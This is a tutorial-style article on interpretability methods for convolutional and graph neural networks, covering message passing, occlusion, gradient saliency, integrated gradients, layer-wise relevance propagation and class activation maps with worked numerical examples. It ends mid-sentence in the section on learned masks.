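# Interpretability methods for convolutional and graph neural networks

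## What convolutional and graph networks compute, and what can be explained about them

A convolutional neural network (CNN) processes data on a regular grid, most often the pixels of an image. A graph neural network (GNN) processes a graph, which is a set of items (nodes) and the links between them (edges), such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule or documents and the citations that connect them. Training on examples adjusts thousands or millions of numerical weights in either kind of network until its outputs match the right answers. Because nobody chooses the weights by hand, a network can sort X-rays or predict a molecule's properties without its developers knowing what it bases its outputs on.

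Interpretability methods try to find the grounds for a network's predictions. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) stress in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* that an explanation must use terms that make sense to people who know the task, such as image patches rather than single pixels. Engineers want explanations to trace failures. Drug regulators usually require a biological mechanism in addition to trial results, and scientists hope to learn anything a network has detected that older models missed.

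### Convolution, channels and pooling

The basic operation of a CNN is convolution. The network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel underneath and adds up the products. Take a single row of pixels 0, 0, 1, 1 (dark on the left, light on the right) and the filter (−1, 1):

- position 1: −1·0 + 1·0 = 0
- position 2: −1·0 + 1·1 = 1
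- position 3: −1·1 + 1·1 = 0

The output 0, 1, 0 marks the spot where dark turns to light. The online textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images* runs the mirror-image filter (1, −1) over a small picture and gets 1 at every step from white to black, −1 at every step from black to white, and 0 elsewhere. On the same picture turned on its side the output is 0 throughout, since this filter responds only to vertical edges. The chapter then starts again from a random filter and lets training find the weights from pairs of inputs and outputs. Ten steps bring it to about (1.04, −0.93). (Strictly speaking the operation is cross-correlation, and true convolution flips the filter first. For a network that learns its filters this makes no difference.)

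A convolutional filter applies the same weights at every position in an image. If an object moves a few pixels to the right, the pattern of outputs moves with it, at least away from the borders. This makes the filter easier to interpret, because one description can cover all of its outputs.

A layer applies many filters in parallel, and each produces its own grid of outputs, called a channel, with one value for each image position. The input photograph has three channels, for red, green and blue. Each filter has a separate set of weights for every channel in its input and sums the results. Dive into Deep Learning's *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels* gives the example of a one-pixel filter with weight +1 on red and −1 on green, whose output changes sign where a red region meets a green one, even if both are equally bright. Real layers are much larger. One that maps 256 channels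 to 256 channels with 3×3 filters has 589,824 weights. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. It may correspond to a single channel or to a direction across several, and the architecture does not guarantee that each feature has its own channel.

After the convolution comes a nonlinear step, usually ReLU, max(0, *x*), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Reversing the row above to 1, 1, 0, 0 makes the filter output 0, −1, 0, which ReLU turns into 0, 0, 0. The channel now responds only to steps from dark to light.

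ReLU also causes much of the difficulty in explaining these networks. Without a nonlinear step, any stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear map. The network's raw score for a class, its logit, would then be a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant, and each pixel would contribute its value times a fixed weight. A score for how much one part of the input contributed to an output is called an attribution. With ReLU, a pixel's effective weight depends on which units output zero, and therefore on the rest of the image.

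Each unit depends on only part of the image, called its receptive field. With 2×2 filters, a unit in the first layer covers four pixels and a unit in the second covers nine. With 3×3 filters, a unit in the third layer covers a 7×7 patch. So units deep in a network can respond to whole objects, while those near the input respond to edges and colours.

Many CNNs shrink the grid between convolutions by pooling, which replaces each small window in each channel with its largest value or its average. Dive into Deep Learning's *Pooling* gives an example of max pooling on a 3×3 grid holding the numbers 0 to 8, where the four overlapping 2×2 windows produce 4, 5, 7 and 8. The other five numbers are not the largest in any window, so small changes to them don't affect the output. An explainer (a procedure that takes a trained network and an input and returns an explanation) that works by changing the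 input slightly would therefore score those five at zero, although a large enough increase in any of them would change the output.

Many modern CNNs end with global average pooling, which reduces each channel to its mean over all positions, and a linear layer then turns those means into one logit per class. The pooling discards position, so a method that locates the evidence for a class has to use an earlier layer. CNNs remain central to computer vision, according to Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutional Neural Networks*, though transformers are now also used there.

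### Message passing

In a GNN every node starts with a list of numbers, its node features: the chemical element of an atom, or the words in a document. Each layer then performs message passing, in which every node updates its state from the states of its neighbours. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models fit one scheme:

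$$h_v' = U\Big(h_v,\ \sum_{u \in N(v)} M(h_v, h_u, e_{uv})\Big)$$

Here $h_v$ is the state of node $v$ before the layer, $h_v'$ is its state afterwards, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $e_{uv}$ describes the edge between $u$ and $v$, for instance the type of bond. The function $M$ computes a message from each neighbour, and $U$ combines the sum of these messages with the node's old state. The network uses the same two functions at every node, much as a CNN uses the same filter at every position.

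To label single nodes, such as papers in a citation network by topic, a graph network classifies each node from its final state. To predict a property of a whole graph, such as a molecule, it first pools all node states into one vector in a readout step. Nodes are numbered arbitrarily, so the readout must use an operation, such as a sum, that gives the same result for any node order.

In a small example with no learned weights, three nodes in a path, a–b–c, hold the values 1, 2 and 3. In each layer, every node adds its neighbours' values to its own.

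| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| After layer 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| After layer 2 | 3 + 6 = 9 | 3 + 6 + 5 = 14 | 6 + 5 = 11 |

Node a ends at 9, and a sum readout gives 34 for the graph. The value of c is part of the 9 even though no edge connects a and c, because it reached b in the first layer and a in the second. Some explainers divide the 9 among the walks along which it arrived. After *k* layers, a node's state carries information from nodes up to *k* edges away, which is the graph's version of a receptive field. This limit can be used to check explanations. For example, a fourth node attached to c could not affect a within two layers, so an explanation that attributes a's value to that node is wrong.

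Three architectures come up again and again in the literature on explaining GNNs, and they differ mainly in how they weight the sum.

Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), which normalises by degree. Write $d_v$ for the number of neighbours of $v$ plus one for the node itself. The update is

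$$h_v' = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(W \sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \frac{h_u}{\sqrt{d_v d_u}}\Big)$$

with $W$ a learned matrix. The normalisation keeps well-connected nodes from swamping the rest. On the path above, leaving out $W$, node a gets 1/2 + 2/√6 ≈ 1.32 after one layer, where the plain sum gave 3.

The graph isomorphism network (GIN) goes back to the plain sum and passes the result through a small neural network (MLP):

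$$h_v' = \mathrm{MLP}\Big((1+\epsilon)\,h_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u\Big)$$

With ε = 0 and no MLP, this is the a–b–c example. GIN uses a sum because it keeps counts. Two neighbours with value 1 and four neighbours with value 1 have the same mean and maximum, but different sums. In *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) proved that GIN is as good at telling graphs apart as any message-passing network, and that no such network can separate two graphs that the Weisfeiler-Lehman test cannot. This older procedure repeatedly relabels every node according to its own label and those of its neighbours.

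That ceiling limits what an explanation can truthfully contain. For example, a network gives the same output for a ring of six identical nodes as for two separate triangles of the same nodes, because every node in either graph has two neighbours just like itself, so all states stay equal at every layer. On these inputs, "it contains a six-membered ring" therefore cannot be the reason for the network's answer, though a chemist might find it a natural one. Designs that can distinguish more graphs exist, but *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) reports that none has replaced the plain sum in routine use.

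In the graph attention network (GAT), the weights in the sum are learned. In *Graph Attention Networks*, Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017) use a small function to score each pair of linked nodes from their current states. A softmax then turns a node's scores into positive coefficients that add up to 1 over its neighbourhood, which includes the node itself. On the path, again without a learned matrix, node a would land between 1 and 2, depending on how much weight b receives. Veličković and colleagues suggested that these coefficients might help with interpretability. However, each coefficient gives only one neighbour's share in one sum in one layer, and later layers can amplify or cancel that share, so the coefficients alone are not attributions.

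### Why image methods do not transfer directly to graphs

Pixels have fixed positions and take a continuous range of values. An explainer can dim one pixel by a hundredth, blur a patch or paint it grey, and the result is still an image that the network can process. The explanation is also easy to display as a heat map over the original image.

Graphs, by contrast, have no fixed coordinates, their nodes differ in how many neighbours they have, and an edge is either present or absent. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, point out that some standard image techniques depend on changing the input gradually, which a list of edges does not allow. Giving the edge b–c in the example a strength of one half would change node a's final value from 9 to 7.5. The network can compute this, but no molecule has half a bond of that sort, and the training data contained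 none. Yuan and colleagues warn that such in-between values can bring new meaning or noise into the graph. Keeping edges strictly on or off avoids the problem but requires a search through subsets of edges, and a graph with only 20 edges has over a million of them.

Even a clean deletion can change the weights of the remaining edges. In the GCN version of the example, removing the edge b–c changes node a's value after one layer from 1.32 to 1.5, although the edge does not touch a. The deletion lowers b's degree, which gives b's message to a more weight. GAT also reweights the remaining neighbours, because their coefficients must again add up to 1. Two edge-deleting explainers on a GCN measure different things if only one recomputes the normalisation, so anyone comparing them should check this.

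The deeper difference is that a graph's structure itself carries information. In some datasets all nodes are alike and the label depends entirely on how they connect, so scoring each node separately explains very little. Many GNN explainers therefore return an explanation subgraph, a selection of nodes and edges offered as the reason for the output. Most people can tell whether a heat map highlights the dog in a photo, but judging a subgraph takes expertise, such as knowing whether a fragment of a molecule is a sensible reason for predicting toxicity.

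### Kinds of explanation

We can ask three separate questions about a trained network: which parts of a given input mattered, what an internal unit represents, and how the layers compute it. The edge filter is small enough that we can answer all three. The two middle pixels mattered for the 1 in the output 0, 1, 0. The channel represents a step from dark to light. It computes this by subtracting each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, and ReLU then sets negative differences to zero.

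In a deep network, knowing which part of an image mattered does not reveal which feature the network detected there or how its layers computed it. A heat map over a bird's head, for example, does not show whether the network responded to the shape of the beak or the colour of the feathers. Knowing that a channel responds to beaks does not establish whether it affected the classification of a particular photograph, or which earlier channels feed it. The least studied question is how the layers compute these features. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that most work on image classifiers deals with the final image features and the classifier on top of them, and described research on the layers underneath as still in its early stages.

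Explanations also differ in scope. A doctor who wants to know why the network flagged a patient's X-ray needs a local explanation, which covers one prediction. Someone deciding whether to approve the network for hospital use would prefer a global explanation, which describes the whole model. Yuan and colleagues see a trade-off between the two for graphs. Local explanations refer to real inputs and are easier to understand, but experts have to check many of them. Global explanations need less checking, but the patterns they contain may not exist in the real world.

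A post hoc explanation is one made after training, for a network not designed to give any. The alternative is a self-explaining network, whose design produces an explanation together with the prediction. One common GNN design has a module that picks out a subgraph and another that predicts from that subgraph alone. Both routes have a cost, according to Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*: post hoc methods may pick out features that merely correlate with the task, and self-explaining networks often lose some accuracy. (The vocabulary is not settled. Yuan and colleagues reserve "interpretable" for models that explain themselves, while Zhang and colleagues use "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably.)

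An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the network computes, and plausible to the extent that it matches what people expect to see. Suppose a network detects pneumonia from chest X-rays by recognising a metal marker that one hospital places in the corner of its images. A heat map over the lungs would look right to any radiologist but would be unfaithful, whereas a faithful heat map would highlight the marker and look like a bug in the explainer. Agreement with an expert therefore cannot establish faithfulness, which requires a test on the network itself. For GNNs, the usual tests are fidelity scores, which measure how the output changes after deleting either the explanation subgraph or everything else.

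## Tracing a CNN's prediction back to pixels and regions

### Occlusion

The most direct way to find out whether part of an image mattered is to cover it and run the network again. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photo of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the top label changed to "tennis ball". In a photo of a car, the strongest channel in the fifth layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. A channel's strong activation is therefore weak evidence that the feature it detects determined the output.

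Write $S(x)$ for the logit of the class under study. The occlusion score of a patch $P$ is

$$A_P = S(x) - S(x \text{ with } P \text{ covered})$$

Anyone who can run the network can compute this without access to its internals, but it takes one run per position. Moving a 32-pixel square in steps of 8 across a 224×224 image takes 625 runs, and covering the pixels one by one takes 50,176. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) report in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that some methods of this type can take hours for a single image.

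They also found that the size of the patch changes the map. In their example, the map focused on the main subject only when the patches were large. One reason is that parts of an image can stand in for each other. If a network needs to see only one of a cat's two ears, covering either ear alone doesn't change the logit, so both ears score zero. A patch big enough to cover both gets a high score. Running occlusion at two or three patch sizes is therefore worthwhile before trusting any of the maps.

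The covering itself can also distort the result. A grey square over a dog's face hides the face but adds a new object with four sharp edges, and the logit may fall because the training data had no such pictures.

### The gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, replaced the hundreds of runs with one backward pass. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, can also compute the derivative of the logit with respect to every pixel value. The saliency of a pixel is the largest absolute derivative among its three colour channels:

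$$M_{p} = \max_{c}\left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{p,c}}\right|$$

For small changes to the image, the network behaves like a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the logit with respect to the pixels. A large derivative means that a tiny change to that pixel would change the logit a lot.

Simonyan and colleagues tested whether such maps locate objects. They took the top 5% of pixels as a first guess at the object, extended it to neighbouring areas of similar colour, and drew a box around the result. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, this gave a top-5 error of 46.4%. The winning entry, which was trained on object locations, reached 29.9%. Their network had learned from class labels alone, so the gradient evidently carries information about location, although the colour step also contributed.

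It is better to differentiate the logit than the probability. A class probability can rise because the class's own logit rises or because the logits of the other classes fall, and a map of the probability mixes the two effects.

The main weakness of the gradient is saturation. For example, the output of the one-input network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, though setting $x$ to 0 would reduce the output to 0. The same thing can happen to the most important part of a picture in an image classifier. Once a unit deep in the network has more than enough evidence, small changes to that evidence no longer affect its output. A zero gradient therefore shows only that a *small* change has no effect.

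In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) objected more generally that a function's derivative at a point has no direct relation to its value there. A logit of 12 and a logit of 2 can have identical gradients, so the gradient cannot be a breakdown of either number.

What people see in the map also depends on whether it shows the signs of the derivatives and whether it caps large values. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out that a ball gets negative derivatives if it is dark on a bright background and positive ones if it is white on a dark background, so they found absolute values clearer for photographs. The sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. A few pixels usually have far larger derivatives than the rest, so the map may come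 out almost entirely black unless the user caps the values (Smilkov and colleagues suggest the 99th percentile).

### Changing the ReLU rule: deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Gradient maps look grainy, and two early methods produced cleaner pictures by changing how the backward pass handles ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation lets a signal through a ReLU if the unit was active on the way forward. Deconvolution, which Zeiler and Fergus used to project a channel's activity back onto the image, ignores the forward pass at this point and lets through only positive signals. Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, applies both conditions. For four ReLU units the three rules give:

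| ReLU's input on the forward pass | Signal arriving from above | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each method requires one forward and one backward pass. Deconvolution depends on max pooling because it records the position of the maximum in each pooling window during the forward pass, then sends the signal back to that position during the backward pass. Springenberg and colleagues trained a network with no pooling layers and found that deconvolution produced no recognisable structure in its higher layers. Guided backpropagation produced sharp images with or without pooling.

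The sharpness is misleading, however. Neither rule computes the gradient of anything the network computes, as Springenberg and colleagues themselves noted, and guided backpropagation discards every signal that would have counted against the class. Smilkov and colleagues looked through 200 images and found its maps the sharpest of the four methods they compared, but prone to failure on images with a uniform background. In pictures with two objects it was also the worst at telling one class from the other. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, give an example with a dog and a cat in the same photo, where the guided maps for "Bernese mountain dog" and "tiger cat" highlight the same areas. Anyone who inherits a guided backpropagation map can make this check in a minute: compute the map for a second class and see whether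 it changes. (Randomisation tests, which replace the trained weights with random ones, later gave stronger grounds for distrust.)

### Gradient times input

The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each input, but most people who look at a heat map want to know how much each input contributed. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a linear model of the capital that two investments will produce in ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second. If someone puts 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the first contributes 1,050 and the second only 100. The gradient is useful for deciding where to put the next dollar, but explaining the total requires multiplying each investment's gradient by the amount invested.

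Gradient times input applies the accountant's calculation to a network:

$$A_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradient × input also takes a single backward pass. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The estimate is exact for a linear model. For $f$ at $x = 2$ it is $2 \times 0 = 0$, so saturation remains a problem.

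Shrikumar and colleagues showed the consequences on a task where they knew the right answer. They trained a CNN on DNA sequences of 200 letters to detect whether the patterns GATA and CAGATG occurred together. Sequences in the negative class contained only one of the two, so the network had to detect both. On a correctly classified sequence, gradient times input missed GATA. Their own method, DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, gave both patterns high scores.

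Multiplying the gradient by the input gives every zero value a score of zero, however the network uses it. If black is stored as 0, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly. Many networks receive images with the average colour subtracted, so pixels of average colour vanish from their maps instead. The multiplication also copies the photograph's edges into the map, which makes it look crisp even where the gradient contains no edge.

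### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues suspected that much of the grain in gradient maps comes from meaningless local variation. They moved an image along a line so short that its two ends look identical to a person, with the network classifying every image on the way correctly. The derivatives for a single pixel still swung widely. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image, compute the gradient map, repeat, and average:

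$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \eta_k), \qquad \eta_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

"SmoothGrad: Removing Noise by Adding Noise" recommends noise with a $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest pixel, and reports little improvement beyond 50 samples. Averaging the gradients of 50 noisy copies of an image takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient, which is still not much. The same averaging works with other gradient methods.

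The evidence for SmoothGrad is visual, because Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth to compare the maps with. A map that looks more coherent may not be more faithful. SmoothGrad also does little about saturation. In the example above, with inputs from 0 to 2 and 20% noise ($\sigma = 0.4$), fewer than one in a hundred samples around $x = 2$ falls below 1, where the function has a slope, so the averaged gradient is about 0.006.

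The noise also pushes some pixels below black or above white, to values that no image can contain. This happens to a pure white pixel in half the samples. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining grain to these impossible values, puts their share at up to about 12.6%, and adapts the sampling to avoid them.

### Integrated gradients

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) addressed saturation by using the gradient along a whole path instead of at one point. The path is a straight line from a baseline $x'$, a reference input that represents the absence of a signal, to the image $x$. The baseline is usually black, in which case the path consists of the image at every brightness from 0% to 100%.

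The formula follows from the chain rule. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along, the input is $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, and the logit changes at the rate

$$\frac{dS}{d\alpha} = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating the left side from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ gives the total change, $S(x) - S(x')$. The right side is already a sum with one term per pixel value, so each term, integrated, can serve as that value's attribution:

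$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

By construction, the attributions add up to $S(x) - S(x')$. This property is completeness.

For $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from the baseline $x = 0$ to the input $x = 2$, and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. This equals the full change in the output, whereas the plain gradient at $x = 2$ is 0.

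In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over $m$ evenly spaced points, each of which needs one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to approximate the integral within 5%. Completeness provides a check that few other methods offer, because the attributions should sum to $S(x) - S(x')$. In the small example, where the sum should be 1, 20 points give 0.9 and 100 points give 0.98. If the sum is off, using more points brings it closer. A correct sum shows that the integral is accurate, but not that the scores have gone to the right pixels.

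#### How far the axioms go

Sundararajan and colleagues derived integrated gradients from requirements that any attribution method should meet, including sensitivity and implementation invariance. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single value and produce different outputs, that value gets a nonzero score. Gradients, deconvolution and guided backpropagation fail this requirement. Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, even if their layers are wired differently.

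Many paths from baseline to image satisfy these requirements, but the straight line is the only single path that also treats interchangeable inputs alike. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the straight path, so it gets the whole output of 1 and $x_2$ gets nothing. Shapley values, which average over the orders in which one could switch the inputs on, give each input ½. Occlusion gives each input 1, since removing either brings the output to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these results "seems somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly points out that the newer uniqueness proofs all fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

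#### Choosing the baseline

The baseline affects the map more than the number of points does. The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ gives a score of zero to any pixel that equals the baseline. The black ball therefore disappears again with a black baseline, and switching to a white baseline makes a white ball disappear instead.

Sundararajan and colleagues suggest two criteria for the baseline. Its logit (or probability) should be near zero, so that the attributions divide up the prediction itself rather than a difference between two predictions. It should also contain no signal, which a low score doesn't guarantee. Someone can alter a photo of a microscope imperceptibly until its score for "elephant" is zero, and attributions measured from that photo would contain traces of the alteration. They note that an image of pure noise also meets both criteria, but a black image gives cleaner edges.

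Since no baseline is neutral for every image, a user relying on an attribution map should compute it with at least two baselines, such as an all-black image and either an all-white image or a heavily blurred copy of the input. Regions that are bright in only one map score highly because of the baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients, with a black image as the baseline, to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The attributions were concentrated on a few small spots that looked like lesions, and were positive around the rim and negative inside. They concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. The gradient at the image alone would not have shown how much each part of the image added to the grade.

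### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced, starts from the logit and hands it down through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides the relevance it has received among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If input $j$ has activation $a_j$ and reaches unit $k$ through the weight $w_{jk}$, its contribution is $a_j w_{jk}$, and the basic rule is

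$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\,R_k$$

Suppose a unit has two inputs that contribute 3 and −1, so its activation is 2, and it has received a relevance of 2. The first input gets $\tfrac{3}{2} \times 2 = 3$ and the second gets $\tfrac{-1}{2} \times 2 = -1$. The two shares add up to the unit's relevance of 2. This property, called conservation, keeps the total relevance the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the logit.

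Biases, the constants that most units add to their sums, complicate conservation. If they count as contributions, they receive a share of the relevance and the pixels get only the remainder. In the saturation example at $x = 2$, the ReLU outputs 0, so the output of 1 comes entirely from the constant. The constant therefore receives all the relevance and $x$ gets none.

This is no accident. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that with biases counted, the basic rule gives exactly gradient times input in a ReLU network, so it shares that method's weaknesses. The alternative is to leave the biases out of the division, and then the result can depend on the wiring. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two small networks,

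- $\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$
- $\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$

which give the same output for every input. At $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 1$ that output is 1. Without biases, LRP assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in the top network but 2 and −1 in the bottom one. Integrated gradients assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in both.

#### The epsilon and gamma rules

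In practice, users of LRP modify the basic rule, for example with the epsilon rule, which adds a small number $\epsilon$ to the denominator (with the same sign as the sum). With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the unit above passes on 2.4 and −0.8, a total of 1.6, and the remaining 0.4 is lost. A unit whose contributions almost cancel, summing to 0.1, would pass on only a sixth of its relevance. The rule therefore conserves less of the relevance to reduce what is passed on by units with little net activity, whose shares would otherwise be large numbers of opposite sign.

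The gamma rule favours positive contributions by replacing each weight $w$ with $w + \gamma \max(0, w)$. With $\gamma = 0.25$, the contributions 3 and −1 become 3.75 and −1, and the relevance of 2 splits into about 2.73 and −0.73. As $\gamma$ grows, the split approaches 2 and 0, which shrinks the negative relevance while conserving the total.

#### Why layers get different rules

Early applications used one rule throughout the network, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe two problems with this. The basic rule produces noise in deep networks because it amounts to using gradients, which vary erratically from pixel to pixel. A rule that strongly favours positive contributions gives smooth maps, but they look much the same for every class because the rule suppresses the negative weights near the output, which largely separate "cat" from "dog".

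The usual recipe therefore changes with depth. Montavon's *Tutorial* (2016), which he revised in 2019, applies it to VGG-16, a well-known image classifier:

- the top layers use the basic rule, which preserves the differences between classes
- the middle layers use epsilon, to remove noise
- the lower layers use gamma (0.25), to spread relevance smoothly over small features
- the pixel layer has a rule of its own, which takes into account the lowest and highest values a pixel can have

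Each layer needs one forward step and one gradient step, so a full map takes about as much compute as a few backward passes. For a photo of a castle with a logit of 11.0, the map shows the castle's outline in red as evidence for the class and a traffic sign in blue as evidence against it. In the tutorial's maps for handwritten digits, the pixel rule colors two empty bars beside a "3" red because ink there would have made it look like an 8. Gradient times input always gives empty pixels a score of zero if their value is zero.

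Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested whether the mixed recipe is better or only looks better. They used the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and about 10,000 Pascal VOC images, all with boxes drawn around the objects, and computed how much of the positive relevance fell inside the box. The mixed recipes, which in their version use a close relative of the gamma rule, placed more of it there than uniform rules did and separated the classes better. This measure assumes that the networks rely on the object rather than its surroundings. They checked this by covering each in turn, and covering the object lowered the logit more.

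These LRP rules have several settings with no principled values. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) identifies the need to adjust them to the dataset as the rules' main problem. Even the treatment of max pooling varies. Montavon treats it as average pooling in the backward pass, whereas *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) gives all the relevance to the winning position. Two LRP maps of the same prediction can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the network, and a user who tunes the settings until the map looks sensible is selecting for plausibility. Reports of LRP maps should state the rule used for every layer.

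### Class activation maps

Every method so far except occlusion with large patches scores single pixels. Class activation maps (CAM), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2016, score regions, using the last convolutional layer. They rely on a particular ending to the network: global average pooling followed by one linear layer. Let $A^k_p$ be the activation of channel $k$ at position $p$, $Z$ the number of positions, and $w_k$ the weight of channel $k$ for the class. Leaving out the bias, the logit is

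$$S = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_p A^k_p = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_p \underbrace{\sum_k w_k A^k_p}_{M_p}$$

Swapping the two sums expresses the logit as an average of $M_p$ over positions, and these values form the map. The breakdown is exact and needs almost no computation beyond the forward pass.

Class activation mapping works because global average pooling gives a channel the same weight $w_k$ at every position. VGG-16 lacks this pooling. It feeds the final feature grid into three fully connected layers, where each position has its own weights, so a channel has no single $w_k$. Replacing those layers and retraining would produce a map, but the map would explain a different network.

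Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju and colleagues in the same year, removes the restriction by computing a weight for each channel from the gradient. It averages the gradient over all positions, multiplies each channel by its average, adds up the channels, and drops negative values:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_p \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_p}, \qquad M_p = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_p\Big)$$

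Grad-CAM needs a backward pass through only the last few layers and works on almost any CNN. If the network ends in global average pooling, the gradient is the same at every position, so Grad-CAM produces the same map as CAM up to a constant factor, except that it sets negative values to zero.

In other networks the averaging can go wrong. Take a single 2×2 channel and a logit equal to four times the top right activation:

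| Position | Activation | Gradient | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Top right | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM returns the activations unchanged. Its brightest spot is the top left, which does not affect the logit. Raising that activation from 4 to 400 would leave the output at 8.

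HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin proposed in 2020, multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position before summing over channels. In this example it gives 0, 8, 0, 0, which is correct and adds up to the logit. The result is exact whenever only one linear layer follows. When several ReLU layers come between the activations and the logit, as in VGG-16, HiResCAM is gradient times input applied to an inner layer, and saturation can affect it as it affects ordinary gradient times input. Still, it needs no more computation than Grad-CAM, and there is little reason to prefer Grad-CAM where the two disagree.

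All three have low resolution. In a typical network, the last convolutional layer reduces a 224×224 image to a 7×7 grid, so each cell covers a block of 32×32 pixels, and the smooth blobs in published figures come from enlarging 49 numbers. Each cell's receptive field is also much larger than its block. A bright cell over a bird's head means that the unit at that position contributed to the class score, but the unit may have been responding to the branch underneath.

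### Random and learned masks

Masks return to the idea of occlusion without its fixed square. RISE, from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko in 2018, hides random parts of the image thousands of times. Each mask starts as a coarse grid of zeros and ones, enlarged with soft edges. A pixel's score is the average output over the runs in which it was visible:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{N\,p}\sum_{n=1}^{N} S(x \odot m_n)\,m_{n,i}$$

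Here $m_n$ is the $n$th mask, $\odot$ multiplies image and mask pixel by pixel, and $p$ is the share of the image left visible on average. (RISE normally uses the class probability for $S$.)

Because RISE hides many regions at once, it can detect parts that stand in for each other, such as the cat's two ears, which occluding one small square at a time misses. Like occlusion, it needs only the network's outputs. Pixels that don't affect the output can still score well above zero. For example, if the output is 1 when a certain patch is visible and 0 otherwise, and half the image is visible on average, the patch scores 1 and every irrelevant pixel scores about 0.5. Only differences within a map are informative, and a colour scale that starts at zero hides this. Since the masks are random, two runs give slightly different maps, and comparing them is an easy way to check whether $N$ was large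 enough.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017) let an optimiser search for the mask. In their formulation the mask $m$ is 1 where the image stays as it is and 0 where a blurred copy replaces it, and gradient descent minimises

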